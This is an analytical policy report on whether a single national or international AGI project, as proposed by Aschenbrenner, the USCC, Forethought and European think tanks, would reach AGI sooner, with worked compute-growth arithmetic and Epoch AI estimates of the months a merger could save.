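# Would a Single National or International AGI Project Be Faster? What the Published Proposals Claim

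## The proposals and what they mean by going faster

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. A handful of companies, most of them American, are competing to build it, each with its own computers, staff and trade secrets. Since 2023, several researchers, think tanks and a commission that advises the US Congress have proposed one large project under public direction that would either take over the work or compete with the companies. A national project answers to one government, which may direct private companies without nationalising them. In an international project, several governments sponsor and oversee the work. Both usually involve consolidation, which means combining the computers, staff and methods of several developers in one project.

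The proposals are named after earlier public ventures. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, where many states share the cost of expensive instruments. Intelsat began in the 1960s as an international consortium for communications satellites. The labels are loose, and Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, who proposes a "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (2024), concedes there that the term could cover very different institutions.

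### Why people propose a single project

Rivalry with China is the clearest motive. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the leading American laboratories would merge under government direction by 2027 or 2028. He calls his main claim descriptive, meaning that he expects the merger whether or not people like it.

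Aschenbrenner also rests much of his case on theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. He doubts that a private company could protect them against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and he writes that security is in some sense reason enough for a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from the same fear, with the assertion that China's ruling party has almost certainly penetrated every American laboratory at the frontier. (The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the developers who build them.)

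Other authors want one project because they fear what several competing projects would do. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that only one institution in the world be allowed to train advanced AI. Brundage makes a milder case for a joint project, which could employ both the best cybersecurity engineer and the best safety researcher. At present each of them helps only one company, and perhaps not the one with the most capable system. If the joint project were far enough ahead, it could also move more slowly.

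For countries without a leading developer, another reason for a joint project is to own a share of the result. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, proposed a new European initiative modeled on CERN. The Center for Future Generations' *How the "CERN for AI" idea could become Europe's path* (2024) takes her proposal as its starting point. The think tank also published two detailed plans, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent and computing capacity that are too small to sustain a frontier developer alone. The most recent plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026),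 would give the United States a majority of the votes but reserve part of the equity for states that stay outside and agree not to train frontier models.

| Date | Document | Sponsor | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | Many states, by treaty | Reduce existential risk through a sole, safety-focused developer and share the benefits |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* ("The Project") | United States, with democratic allies | Secure superintelligence, put it under a government chain of command and win the race |
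| September 2024 | Juijn and colleagues (first European report) | European Union, open to like-minded partners | Build trustworthy AI in Europe and strengthen its economy and security |
| November 2024 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | United States | Race to and acquire AGI |
| 2024 | Brundage (CERN for AI) | A growing coalition of companies and countries | Develop AI securely, safely and in the global interest |
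| 2025 | Petropoulos and colleagues (second European report) | European states with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Pioneer trustworthy general-purpose AI |
| 2025 | *America's Superintelligence Project* | United States | Protect frontier research from espionage and sabotage |
| November 2025 | Abecassis and colleagues (Oxford blueprint) | Several bridge powers | Produce frontier models and safeguard members' sovereignty |
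| January 2026 | Forethought ("Intelsat for AGI") | United States and eight other founding states, open to more | Develop advanced AI for all humanity and prevent destructive uses |

The proposals have different targets. The Commission describes AGI as systems that match or exceed human ability in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is close to what others call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The two European reports and the Oxford blueprint mostly concern competitive general-purpose models, a much nearer goal. A project that produced the next leading model a year sooner would therefore not necessarily reach AGI a year sooner, because AGI may depend on discoveries that funding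 cannot produce on schedule.

### Earlier, further ahead, or less far behind

The claim that a single project would be faster may mean that AGI would arrive earlier, or that one side's lead would grow. A lead is the time by which a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. In European writing, "faster" usually means that a latecomer would narrow the gap to the frontier. These claims are easy to confuse because a project that speeds up seems certain to increase its lead too.

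An example with invented dates shows why it need not. Suppose that, without any project, an American company would reach AGI in January 2030, a Chinese company in January 2031 and a European one in January 2033.

| What happens | US | China | Europe | US lead over China | Europe's gap to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | Jan 2030 | Jan 2031 | Jan 2033 | 12 months | 36 months |
| US merges its companies and gains 6 months | Jul 2029 | Jan 2031 | Jan 2033 | 18 months | 42 months |
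| US does the same; China responds and gains 9 months | Jul 2029 | Apr 2030 | Jan 2033 | 9 months | 42 months |
| US only improves security; China loses 6 months | Jan 2030 | Jul 2031 | Jan 2033 | 18 months | 36 months |
| Europe pools its resources and gains 18 months | Jan 2030 | Jan 2031 | Jul 2031 | 12 months | 18 months |

If China responds to the American merger by centralising its own AGI development, the American lead can shrink even though AGI arrives half a year early. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, says that China might centralise too, and might do so more quickly and efficiently. Better security would increase the American lead without changing when the US reaches AGI, because a rival could no longer save time by copying. Forethought accepts that stronger protection would have this effect, but adds that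 a merged project would also give China more reason to attempt a theft.

Europe's success in the last row does not change the date of the world's first AGI. The second row is also a warning for latecomers, because Europe's gap widens by six months when the frontier moves, even though Europe has lost no time on its own schedule.

An early AGI also does not guarantee an early superintelligence. Forethought's 2024 note points out that a larger American lead would weaken the incentive to race, so a country that sped up now could slow down later. With the 18-month lead in the second row, the United States could stop for a year after July 2029 and resume with a six-month lead. AGI would then have come early, but anything the pause delayed could come later than it would have without the project.

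### From computing power to dates

Attempts to put a number on the time saved usually start from computing power. Training is the process in which a model adjusts its weights while it works through very large quantities of data. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, and its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The total comes from multiplying four things:

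training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that capacity in actual use × seconds of training

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, deliver about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Juijn and colleagues put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 10^25, and they expected the largest data centre then being planned to allow training runs of 10^29 to 10^30 around the end of the decade. (They give the unit as operations per second, but the figures make sense only as totals.) Some proposals also use FLOP counts as legal thresholds. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that only MAGIC should be allowed to train models above 10^24, a tenth of the GPT-4 figure. Forethought's 2026 draft treaty sets its threshold at 10^27.

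Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which reach the same result with fewer calculations. If a new method halves the calculations a task requires, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25 by the old standard. Juijn and colleagues reproduce a chart from the research group Epoch AI in which, between 2014 and the early 2020s, physical computing grew about 17 million-fold and better algorithms contributed a further factor of about 22,000. The combined increase is nearly 400 billion-fold. Consolidation can raise both factors, because merging data centres increases training compute and sharing secret methods improves algorithms. A project that tripled its training compute and doubled the gain from algorithms would have six times the effective compute.

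How much time a sixfold increase saves depends on how fast effective compute was growing anyway. If it grows by a factor *g* every year, a single jump by a factor *k* saves

years saved = log *k* ÷ log *g*

Suppose that effective compute grows fourfold a year and that AGI requires 1,024 times today's level. Without a single project, AGI arrives in year five. A merger that produces a one-time fourfold increase in effective compute brings that date forward to year four. A later milestone that needs another 1,024-fold increase moves from year ten to year nine. This is a one-off gain, in which every later date comes one year earlier and growth continues at the old pace.

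A project that raised the growth rate itself would save more time at each successive milestone. If effective compute grew eightfold a year instead of fourfold, the first milestone would arrive after three years and four months and the second after six years and eight months, so the saving would double from the first to the second. Merging existing companies looks much more like the one-off case, because they can pool their existing chips only once. A lasting increase in the growth rate would need a continuing source, such as permanently faster construction of power plants and data centres, or a research staff that keeps becoming more productive.

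The formula implies that the faster the field already moves, the less time a given jump saves. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the largest training run will grow 2.4-fold a year, from $480 million in 2025 to about $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that such estimates are unreliable. On that trend, doubling a budget once puts a project nine to ten months ahead on spending. The gain in effective compute would be worth less time, because chips and algorithms also improve, so effective compute grows faster than spending. All of this assumes that AGI arrives at some level of effective compute. If it depends on a missing idea instead, extra chips help only to the extent that they help someone find it.

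### Four questions for any claim of speed

Any claim that a project would speed up AGI needs a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the project. Forethought's 2026 note compares its international project with three alternatives: an American government project, regulated private companies and a global project under the United Nations. Compared with a purely American project, the international one might gain a larger lead over rivals by pooling several countries' resources, but the additional bureaucracy might make it fall behind. Baselines also change over time. Juijn and colleagues asked for €30–35 billion over three years in September 2024, and the second European report repeated the figure a week after OpenAI and its partners had announced a venture to invest $100 billion in American data centres.

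A single project could save time by combining computers, by using public money and legal powers, or by pooling researchers and methods. The route determines what evidence would count, and whether to expect a one-off gain or a higher growth rate. For example, someone who expects a merger to help by combining chips would have to show that the chips can work together on one training run, while someone who expects public money to help would have to show that companies are short of money.

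An estimate of how much faster a project would be needs to give a number of months, name the milestone, and specify whether those months bring AGI forward, add to a lead or close a gap. A figure such as "three times the compute" becomes a number of months only when divided by the normal rate of growth in compute.

Forethought's 2024 note lists bureaucracy, weaker innovation and hostile action by China among the things that could offset the benefit of combining computing power, and it leaves the net effect uncertain. An estimate of that effect should cover both the American project and China's. For example, if a merger provides nine months' worth of extra computing but halts work for six, it saves three months. If it also prompts China to speed up by four months, AGI still comes sooner, but the American lead shrinks by a month.

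## What the American calls for a national project say about speed

The best-known American calls for a national project sound urgent, but they contain little argument that one project would reach AGI sooner than several companies would. They are mostly about theft, control and China. Speed comes up in passing, or as something the project must not lose while it pursues other goals.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

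Aschenbrenner's *The Project* has separate passages on military power, the chain of command, security, safety and international stability, but none on speed. Besides theft, his main worry is that superintelligence will be a weapon, which he thinks an elected government should command rather than a chief executive. He also doubts that competing companies would slow down when safety required it. In his example, safety test results are ambiguous, and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is pressing ahead. He would rather have a government make that decision, though he is not confident that it would decide well.

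Aschenbrenner's remarks on speed are brief. He predicts that the leading laboratories will merge, Congress will provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the project will "use every GPU we can find". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip used for most AI training.) He also predicts that a trillion-dollar cluster of connected chips will be built "in record-speed". He does not say how long the cluster would take to build, or how much longer several companies would need to build the same capacity.

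His dates do not show whether a national project would be faster, because they already assume the project. He expects it to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. In 2028 or 2029 he expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly, and by 2030 he expects superintelligence. He gives no dates for a world in which the companies stay separate, so readers cannot calculate how much time the project would save. He expects AI research to make a decade's progress in one year, but that speed would come from a hundred million copies of AGI, and competing companies could put their own AGIs to the same work.

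Aschenbrenner claims that the project would protect America's lead from Chinese theft, but better security does not make AGI arrive sooner. A government could try to protect several separate companies in the same way, but the measures he envisions (extreme vetting, constant monitoring, rooms built for classified work, and less freedom to leave) would make it hard for them to continue as ordinary businesses.

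He also gives reasons to expect a slow start. He predicts that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He hopes that officials will act a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, because they will need the time to tighten security, learn the subject and "build a functioning merged lab". If a merged lab needs close to two years to work well, it can do little to speed up AGI that is three years away.

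In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says he expects only two or three leading developers to remain even without a national project, as clusters come to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That would also limit the gain from merging them. He does not calculate the gain, but merging three equal companies would give the project at most three times the computing power of each. If effective compute were growing fourfold a year, a tripling would be worth about nine and a half months of growth.

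Several of his predictions carry dates. The one about leaks comes from a passage that Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quoted.

| Aschenbrenner's date | Prediction | Can anyone check it by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 to 24 months of June 2024 | Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | The deadline has passed, but successful espionage seldom becomes public |
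| 2025 or 2026 | AI earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year and beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | Yes |
| 2026 or 2027 | Officials across Washington ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project | Partly; the period runs to the end of 2027 |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The project starts, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site | It could come true early, but it cannot fail before the end of 2028 |
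| 2027 or 2028 | AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office jobs widely | As above |
| 2028 to 2030 | An intelligence explosion, then superintelligence | Very unlikely |

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach scored the predictions as of 21 May 2026. Most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on course. The political ones had done much worse. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and the US had loosened its export controls. Dubach calls the scores provisional because some deadlines have not passed. Even so, AI had kept roughly to Aschenbrenner's schedule without the merger, so rapid progress is no evidence that his project would speed it up.

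### The Commission's program

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposes two measures for its Manhattan Project-like program. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so this authority would let them make longer commitments. The secretary of defense would also give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two ratings that put urgent defense orders ahead of a supplier's other business.

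The recommendation does not mention merging companies, computers or staff. As written, the program could fund five competing laboratories. Any time it saved would come from public money and priority orders, which could speed up construction whether or not the companies merged.

Only one phrase in the recommendation concerns the rate of progress. The contracts should advance the policy "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", which describes the speed the Commission wants but not how much faster the program would be than the companies alone. The Commission also offered no specific funding plans, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* points out. The Commission's definition of AGI would also make a date hard to set, because it combines systems "as good as" people with systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task,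 and the two could arrive years apart.

All 12 commissioners voted for the report. But they voted on the whole document, which has 32 recommendations, so the vote is weak evidence that each commissioner had thought hard about this recommendation.

The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), has more than twenty pages on AI, covering chips, cloud computing, models, data and military uses. The discussion contains no estimate of the time an AGI program would save, and AGI itself comes up only in the recommendation. There are, however, estimates of how far China was behind:

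- More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind.
- Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, put the gap at two years or more that April.
- An American think tank estimated in August that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips.

By June 2024 some analysts thought that two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 by certain measures. The Commission did not ask whether its program would turn a one-year lead into a two-year lead or only stop the lead from shrinking, though it could have done so with figures like these. The chapter's discussion of keeping America ahead in AI is mostly about holding China back, for example through export controls on chips and restrictions on renting computing power from abroad.

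The same chapter lists "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's difficulties. It also cites researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, who found that most of the Chinese public funds for steering capital into strategic industries disappoint. They blame unrealistic goals, bureaucracy, incompetent managers and fear of risk. The Commission does not explain how an American program would avoid these problems. But it credits Chinese state support with clear successes in batteries and electric vehicles, where the main task was to manufacture on a huge scale. That record is much more encouraging for a national project if AGI mostly requires more chips and power stations than if it requires new ideas.

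Commissioner Jacob Helberg came closest to explaining how the government could speed up AI development. He told Reuters that infrastructure such as energy supply was a bottleneck and, in Digital Watch's paraphrase, suggested simpler rules for data centres as one way to accelerate AI. If permits and power are holding American developers back, simpler rules would help every company that wants to build, even without a merger.

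### Is China racing?

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, criticised the recommendation on the day the Commission published it. Helberg had also told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", and Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages where the Commission urges the US to race. China's 2017 national AI plan does aim for world leadership by 2030, but Lovely read its targets for the size of the industry as ordinary industrial growth. He argued that a commission proposing an arms race should have presented its evidence, though he did not claim to have shown that China was not racing.

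Lovely also listed technical mistakes, and the chapter on emerging technologies does contain some. It refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge had checked the text, though they are not evidence about Chinese intentions. It would therefore be unwise to assume that the word "racing" reflects a worked-out theory of AI progress.

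Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, later defended it in an interview with Axios (2025) without mentioning Lovely. When the interviewer asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had just impressed American developers, Kuiken said Americans should assume that China could surprise them at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they had thought.

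Kuiken treats speed as insurance against a secret Chinese effort. If missing such an effort would be harmful enough, haste can make sense without proof that it exists. But this argument supports anything that would speed up American AI, including help for separate companies. It also leaves out the chance that declaring an American race would provoke the Chinese effort Kuiken fears.

One reader told Lovely that a 2017 plan is a poor guide to what China's leaders want now, and that DeepSeek's progress showed how close Chinese developers were. Lovely accepted that the plan was not the best evidence, but still thought it telling that the Commission had found nothing better. The Commission receives classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex, so its public report may omit some of what its members knew, which weakens Lovely's inference.

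USCC's later research paper, *Two Loops* (March 2026), repeats the definition of AGI but describes a different contest, centered on China's use of open models (models that anyone can download) across its factories. Open models reduce the computing power that companies need to use AI, so Chinese industry can collect valuable data without the most advanced chips. The paper warns that this could give China an advantage even if American controls on training compute succeed. This does not rule out a Chinese AGI project, but if China intends to win through its factories, reaching AGI a few months earlier may not be the most useful American response.

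### Speed against security

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year on *America's Superintelligence Project* and interviewed more than 100 specialists for it. They write of an "imperative for speed" when they discuss whether people can control superintelligence. They say a national project would have to assess its methods of control before deciding which capabilities to develop and when, but they want it to balance that caution against the risk that China builds superintelligence first. As a sign of this risk, they cite Chinese infrastructure investments worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power, which they say "could be viewed" as a first step towards a national superintelligence strategy.

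In the Harrises' argument, the need for speed limits how careful the project can be, and centralisation does not make the project faster. Much of what they recommend would take time. American data centres depend on Chinese components, and the Harrises expect that moving the supply chains to the US "will take years". The project would also need a new data centre with security built in from the start, and some of the security measures would first require months or years of research.

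Yet the Harrises also think there may be very little time. In April 2025 they reported that many in Silicon Valley believed AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. If so, they write, construction of a secure one-gigawatt data centre might have to begin within months.

These timescales are hard to reconcile. If superintelligence is two years away and a secure site takes three years to build, a project that waits for the site will be slower than the companies it replaces. Starting in existing buildings would let it keep up, but Chinese parts in them may give spies or saboteurs a way in. The Harrises acknowledge this dilemma and say there are ways to reduce the danger from existing components, though these have drawbacks.

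They think security is worth the delay because, until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". In one of their scenarios, an American laboratory comes close to superintelligence, and Chinese intelligence copies what it needs to reproduce the work. Chinese agents then quietly sabotage the laboratory while Chinese companies finish reproducing the work. If this is realistic, a slower project with good security could beat a faster one with bad security.

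How realistic this is depends on how much a thief could do with stolen weights. China would also need enough chips to run and improve the model. The evidence that thefts have already happened is partly anonymous. Insiders told the Harrises that foreign states regularly stole leading models, and one researcher mentioned a running joke that their own employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

The Harrises would also try to lengthen the lead by slowing China down. They want the project to work with counterintelligence operations that disrupt rival programmes, and to use new AI capabilities in those operations as soon as the capabilities can "buy America time".

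A former OpenAI researcher whom they quote suggests that private companies have not tightened their security because a company that did so might fall behind the others. This supports common rules, since no company loses ground to a domestic competitor when all of them bear the same burden. Either a merged project or a law imposing the same security standard on every frontier company would achieve that.

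### What the Manhattan and Apollo comparisons can prove

Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb mainly as an example of a government that hesitates and then mobilises. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. An advisory committee followed, but it achieved little at first. Enrico Fermi, who was studying chain reactions, waited months for a grant of $6,000, and Szilard believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December.

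His more recent example is the spring of 2020, when Congress responded to Covid within weeks by appropriating more than 10% of GDP. Such cases make it believable that Washington could one day spend enormous sums on AGI at short notice. They are a poor guide to what happens when a government merges competitors, because no companies were competing to build the bomb. Public funding made an immediate difference to Fermi's research because it had almost no money.

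A public project on the scale of Apollo would only roughly match the investment already announced for one private AI venture. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's calculation that the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the programme that put astronauts on the Moon, each cost 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, which would be about $100 billion a year today. The article notes that this is roughly the yearly investment promised for Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners.

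Kuiken draws a different lesson from the same history. The Commission had left the details of an AGI project to the executive branch, but he told Axios that it would have to use contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and Apollo "were all contracts with industry". His comparison is an argument for making the government a customer, which could buy from several suppliers at once. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks the relationship might resemble the one between the Department of Defense and Boeing, but he also suggests a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, which would be much closer to a merger.

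His one historical case of pooling is the Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt combined British and American work on the atomic bomb. He proposes a similar agreement among the democracies, and expects a united effort to have more resources and talent and to control the whole supply chain. That is plausible, but he does not estimate how much later the bomb would have been ready without the agreement, which he would need to do to use the case as evidence about speed.

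Centralising the wartime project under government control did not keep it fully secret or preserve the American monopoly for long. Soviet spies obtained American designs, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Government security may still be far better than a start-up's.

### What the United States has set up

As of early October 2026, the United States had no merged AGI project. Dubach found in May that the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. That law is the basis of the priority ratings the Commission had asked for.

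The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closest to a national AGI project in name and ambition. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, compares the programme's urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' computers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The government pools its own resources and works with private companies to speed up science in fields such as energy and biotechnology, but the companies keep their own AGI research, computers and staff.

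In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as a form of self-policing. The companies promise internal controls and outside auditors, an arrangement that presupposes they remain separate.

In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). The appointment fits Aschenbrenner's forecast that national security officials would take over the subject. It did not by itself combine any company's chips or researchers, and Aschenbrenner's deadline for a merger is the end of 2028.

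## Merging the computers of several companies

The most direct way for a merger to save time is to use several companies' chips on one model. Forethought expects a speedup from combining computing power but doesn't estimate its size. The most detailed published estimate comes from Epoch AI. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates how large a training run an American national project could carry out by the end of 2027.

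Berg and Ho define the project as one in which the US government starts the work, the private sector's AI chips come under its control, and spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They assume ample money and political support and ask only what the physical limits would allow, so their result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. They neither recommend such a project nor predict that one will happen.

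### How Epoch AI arrives at 2 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho base one of their two calculations on a budget. They suppose that the project spends $244 billion in each of three years, 80% of it on hardware. That annual sum is about 0.8% of American GDP today, the same share as NASA's budget at the peak of Apollo. (Aschenbrenner's figure for Apollo is half of that share.)

They then convert dollars into computing power. Their yardstick is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which provides about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. They expect value for money to improve by 30% a year, so three years of spending buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years would at the starting price. Training can also use 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. Finally, they assume that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and uses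 40% of the chips' capacity:

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The other calculation starts from the chips that buyers in the United States were expected to own anyway. Berg and Ho used Nvidia's revenue and the American share of the world's AI computing power to estimate that the country had $99 billion worth of AI hardware in mid-2025. They projected further purchases of about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the total would equal roughly 27 million H100s, which they write could deliver about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

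They do not spell out that last step, and the figure of 3 × 10^29 FLOP looks high. Nvidia rates the H100 at almost 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. At 40% of capacity, as in the budget calculation, 27 million H100s would deliver about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. They would have to run at about 65% of capacity to reach 3 × 10^29.

Berg and Ho's headline figure, 2 × 10^29, lies between their two results and still holds after this correction. It is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of xAI's Grok 3, which they took to be the largest model at the time. They also conclude that a government could find the 7.4 gigawatts of power that such a run would need at a single site.

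### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho say the project could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years. Public money contributes very little to this, because a budget of $244 billion is only 6% more than the $230 billion a year that they expected American buyers to spend without any project. The government would mostly take over chips that companies were going to buy and use them for a single training run.

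Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If companies kept their computers separate and the largest run grew fourfold a year from then, it would reach 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho's figure is 12.5 times higher, and a single company whose runs kept growing fourfold a year would need another 1.8 years to reach it.

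The result depends on the growth rate. Training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but Epoch AI's central estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is fivefold, with a range of four to six. At fivefold growth, the same run would come only about 1.2 years early.

Merging accounts for a little over half of the two years. Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that consolidation would multiply the largest project's computing power by four to five, which they equate to about one year. If merging supplies a factor of 4.5 out of the 12.5, the remaining factor of about 2.8 has to come from giving one run a larger share of the chips than companies do.

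Companies use most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. In Berg and Ho's calculation, every AI chip in the country works on the same model for more than three months. Chatbots, cloud services and the systems that choose what people see on social media would have to shut down for that time. A government might order this in a war, but it is a much more drastic step than a merger. A single company could also do this with its own chips, but it would lose its business. The one-year figure is therefore a better estimate of what merging would achieve.

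### From a multiple of compute to months

The first section converted a multiple of compute into time using a formula that can be derived as follows. Suppose the leading company has compute *C* today and this grows by a factor *g* every year, so that after *t* years it has *C* × *g*^*t*. A merged project that starts with *k* times as much and grows at the same rate has *k* × *C* × *g*^*t*. The company reaches that amount *s* years later, where *g*^*s* = *k*. Taking logarithms gives *s* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*.

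With Berg and Ho's middle value of *k* = 4.5 and fourfold annual growth, the saving is 1.50 ÷ 1.39, or about 1.1 years.

The merger saves 1.1 years in reaching a given amount of training compute, but the time saved in reaching a given level of ability may differ, because algorithms improve too. The Epoch chart that Juijn and colleagues reproduce shows a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, which is about threefold a year if it took nine years. With training compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. If the merger does not speed up algorithmic progress, it brings a given level of ability forward by only about 0.6 years (1.50 ÷ 2.48, the natural logarithms of the merger's gain in compute and of 12). The merged project would have the chips 1.1 years early, but the best algorithms at that date would be less than a third as efficient as those the company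 would have used when it reached the same number of chips.

The estimate of 0.6 years may be too low, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on the computing power available for experiments, and responded to it immediately, a merger would raise both factors in effective compute, and the saving would return to 1.1 years. But researchers also need time to think of experiments and interpret the results, so a saving between 0.6 and 1.1 years seems most likely for a merger of this size.

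The gain from merging companies' computers, whatever its size, would come only once, and it might even shrink. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry around them by taking a rising share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. A project that took over every chip in the country on its first day would have no share left to gain at home, and could grow only as fast as manufacturers delivered new chips.

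If the project's computing power then tripled each year, while the company it replaced would have quadrupled its own, a 4.5-fold advantage would disappear in a little over five years. Milestones soon after the merger would come about a year early, but those five years later would come at almost the same time as without it. By then the company would have held most of the chips anyway, so much of the merger would have happened through the market without the government.

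### How the companies divide the chips

Berg and Ho do not name the companies behind their factor of four to five. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of the leading developers at the end of 2025, which can be used to recalculate the factor. The estimates cover all the chips each developer uses for research, training and serving customers, including rented ones. They are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

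| Developer | Computing power in December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The figure for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres draw. The computing power that Google and Meta give their AI laboratories is harder to estimate, because their other businesses use the same kinds of chips.

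A merger of all five developers would have about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI. If computing power grows fourfold a year, OpenAI would need 11 months to reach that total. The gap is about six months when measured in effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress. Replacing one developer's estimate at a time with either end of its uncertainty interval gives a multiple between 2.8 and 3.9, and changes the 11 months to between nine and twelve.

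Berg and Ho's factor is higher, probably because they were considering more than the laboratories' computers. The five developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and about 16 million would have been running if installation took three months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the same share applies to the 16 million, about 11.5 million would have been running in the United States, 6.6 times OpenAI's total.

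| What the project merges | Multiple of the largest company's compute | Months saved if compute grows 4× a year | Months saved if compute grows 5× a year | Months saved if effective compute grows 12× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.7 | 4½ | 4 | 2½ |
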